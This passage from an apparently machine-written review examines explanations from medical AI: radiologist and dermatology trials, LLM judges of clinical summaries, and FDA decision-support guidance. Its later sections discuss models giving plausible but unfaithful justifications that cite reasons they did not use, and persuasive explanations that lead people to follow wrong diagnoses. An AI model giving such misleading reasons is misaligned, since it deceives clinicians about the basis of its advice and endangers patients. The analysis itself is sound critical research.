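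The survey also can't show whether clinicians would notice a bad explanation, because Hou and Wang removed examples with obviously incorrect or irrelevant information beforehand. Some participants wanted more evidence and suggested adding confidence levels or references to treatment protocols to the written reasons. Participants ranked patient retrieval last for use in real clinical settings, but more of them said it increased trust than said the same about either kind of highlighting.

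### Radiologists' decisions with three kinds of advice

To find out whether a justification helps, researchers have to measure decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no help. The other three each received a different form of advice from GPT-4, with its mistakes left in: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

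| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice (95% interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

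(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. These rates also come from only a few cases, since GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was wrong on just four.

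Part of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists followed most of its correct diagnoses in every group. To separate the effect of format from that of better advice, the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats. Accuracy was then 77.6% without advice, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with five and 94.0% with reasoning, so reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list. But judging by the percentages, only about eight cases remained, and reasoning still had an advantage in a regression on all the cases that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. The format may therefore matter, but 12.2 points is too high an estimate of its effect.

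Errors in the explanation made little difference to whether radiologists followed a correct diagnosis. With step-by-step reasoning, they did so 90.8% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0% when it contained errors. They may have already known the answer, but nothing in their decisions suggests that they penalized bad reasons.

The three groups found the advice about equally helpful, so ratings alone would not have shown the differences between the formats. Readers of the list of five followed wrong advice most often, but they did not find the list any less useful.

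### Explanations for skin diagnoses when the AI is wrong

A larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), compared laypeople with physicians and reported separately what happened when the AI was wrong. First, 623 laypeople tried to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an image model, which was right about 10 and wrong about 2. Some saw only the model's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important regions, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The table shows how the help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

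| Help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best overall result because they made people follow the AI more, and the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would be better than the prediction alone only when the AI was right more than 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5) = 58% of the time. A developer who reported only the overall gain of 7.7 points would hide how much the benefit depends on the AI's accuracy.

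The explanations rarely contained invented signs and more often applied real criteria to features that were unclear in the photograph. When the image model mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Laypeople can't easily tell that this explanation is weak, and Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

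In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely diagnoses for 12 photographs of skin conditions. Without help, their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and a written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of help, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

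That conclusion is premature, because accuracy of 11.5% has little room to fall. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has deferred to it, but her accuracy is the same. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, as Spitzer and colleagues did, would settle the question. Medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is some better evidence that expertise helps. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations did not prevent the harm.

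Written explanations did improve the physicians' sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without any AI. When physicians saw the AI's answer and explanation before making their own diagnosis rather than after, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher. Asking for the doctor's own view first is a sensible precaution, although the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

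Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, with only moderate agreement (kappas of 0.42 and 0.37). Their ratings were a poor guide to how the explanations affected laypeople. When the AI was right, laypeople were 11.7 points more accurate with low-quality written explanations than with low-quality heat maps. They were evidently following the text regardless of how experts rated it.

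### Language models as substitute raters

Clinicians' time is expensive, so many studies use a language model as the judge. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared such judges with seven human raters. Both scored summaries of patients' earlier visits on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organization. The model judges saw the original notes, so they could check whether the notes supported the summaries.

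On 40 test summaries, the best single judge, GPT-o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human scores (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854). The best team of agents reached 0.768 (0.710 to 0.814). A human took about ten minutes per summary, while GPT-o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. On a second task, summarizing a patient's active problems, GPT-o3-mini's correlation with human scores fell to 0.710.

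The team consisted of an agent told to score high, an agent told to score low, and an orchestrator that reported the consensus. In one example, the human raters and the single judge gave a summary 3 out of 5 for organization. The team gave it a 5 because the agent told to score low also gave it a 5, and the orchestrator treated their agreement as decisive. This is only one case. The team did better than the single judge on overall shift from the human scores, which was significant for the single judge (p < 0.001) but not for the team (p = 0.353). The single judge seems to have been better at telling good summaries from bad ones but slightly too generous or too strict on average.

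These figures support using a judge for summaries like the ones in the test, but they don't show that it can judge the reasons given for a prediction. Croxford and colleagues checked whether judges favored summaries from particular models and found no sign of it, but they did not test whether length or format raised the judges' scores.

That risk is serious when comparing agents with a standalone model, because agents tend to write longer texts with more headings. Longer texts aren't necessarily more helpful. In the radiology experiment, the lists of five diagnoses were the longest texts, averaging 209 words, but helped radiologists least.

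A researcher can test for this bias by changing the layout and keeping the content. Suppose a judge gives the agents' reports 4.4 and the single model's paragraphs 3.9. A program then puts the paragraphs' text under the agents' headings without changing a word, and the score rises to 4.3. Layout would account for 0.4 of the 0.5 points. The researcher can test for length in the same way, by adding sentences that repeat what the text already says. The researcher should also include some texts with a falsified laboratory value, to confirm that the judge lowers its score for a real error.

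### What the FDA expects clinicians to be able to review

In the United States, whether a doctor can check a software recommendation affects how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. The agency's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which decision-support software a 2016 law excludes from regulation as a medical device. Among other criteria, the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" (quoted in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*), so that she does not rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the 2026 guidance keeps this legal test. The FDA regulates software that fails the test as a device but does not forbid it.

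According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The software should also give the clinician relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

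Software could provide everything on this list and still give plausible but unfaithful justifications. No item requires evidence that the stated reasons influenced a particular prediction, and a developer could describe a model's training and validation accurately while the model gave invented reasons for each patient. An unfaithful justification, if grounded, may even help the doctor reach her own view from the record, which is part of the criterion's purpose.

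But it would be hard to argue that such a justification itself meets the criterion. If the model relied on age and the text cites lactate, a doctor who checks the lactate has reviewed an argument for the recommendation but not its basis. I think the sounder reading is that developers should present a justification as the basis only if they have evidence from counterfactual edits that it is, and should otherwise label it as supporting information. The FDA has not stated this, and a lawyer could defend a looser reading in which the basis is the patient's data and the medical evidence.

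The rules for language models in particular are still unsettled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments.
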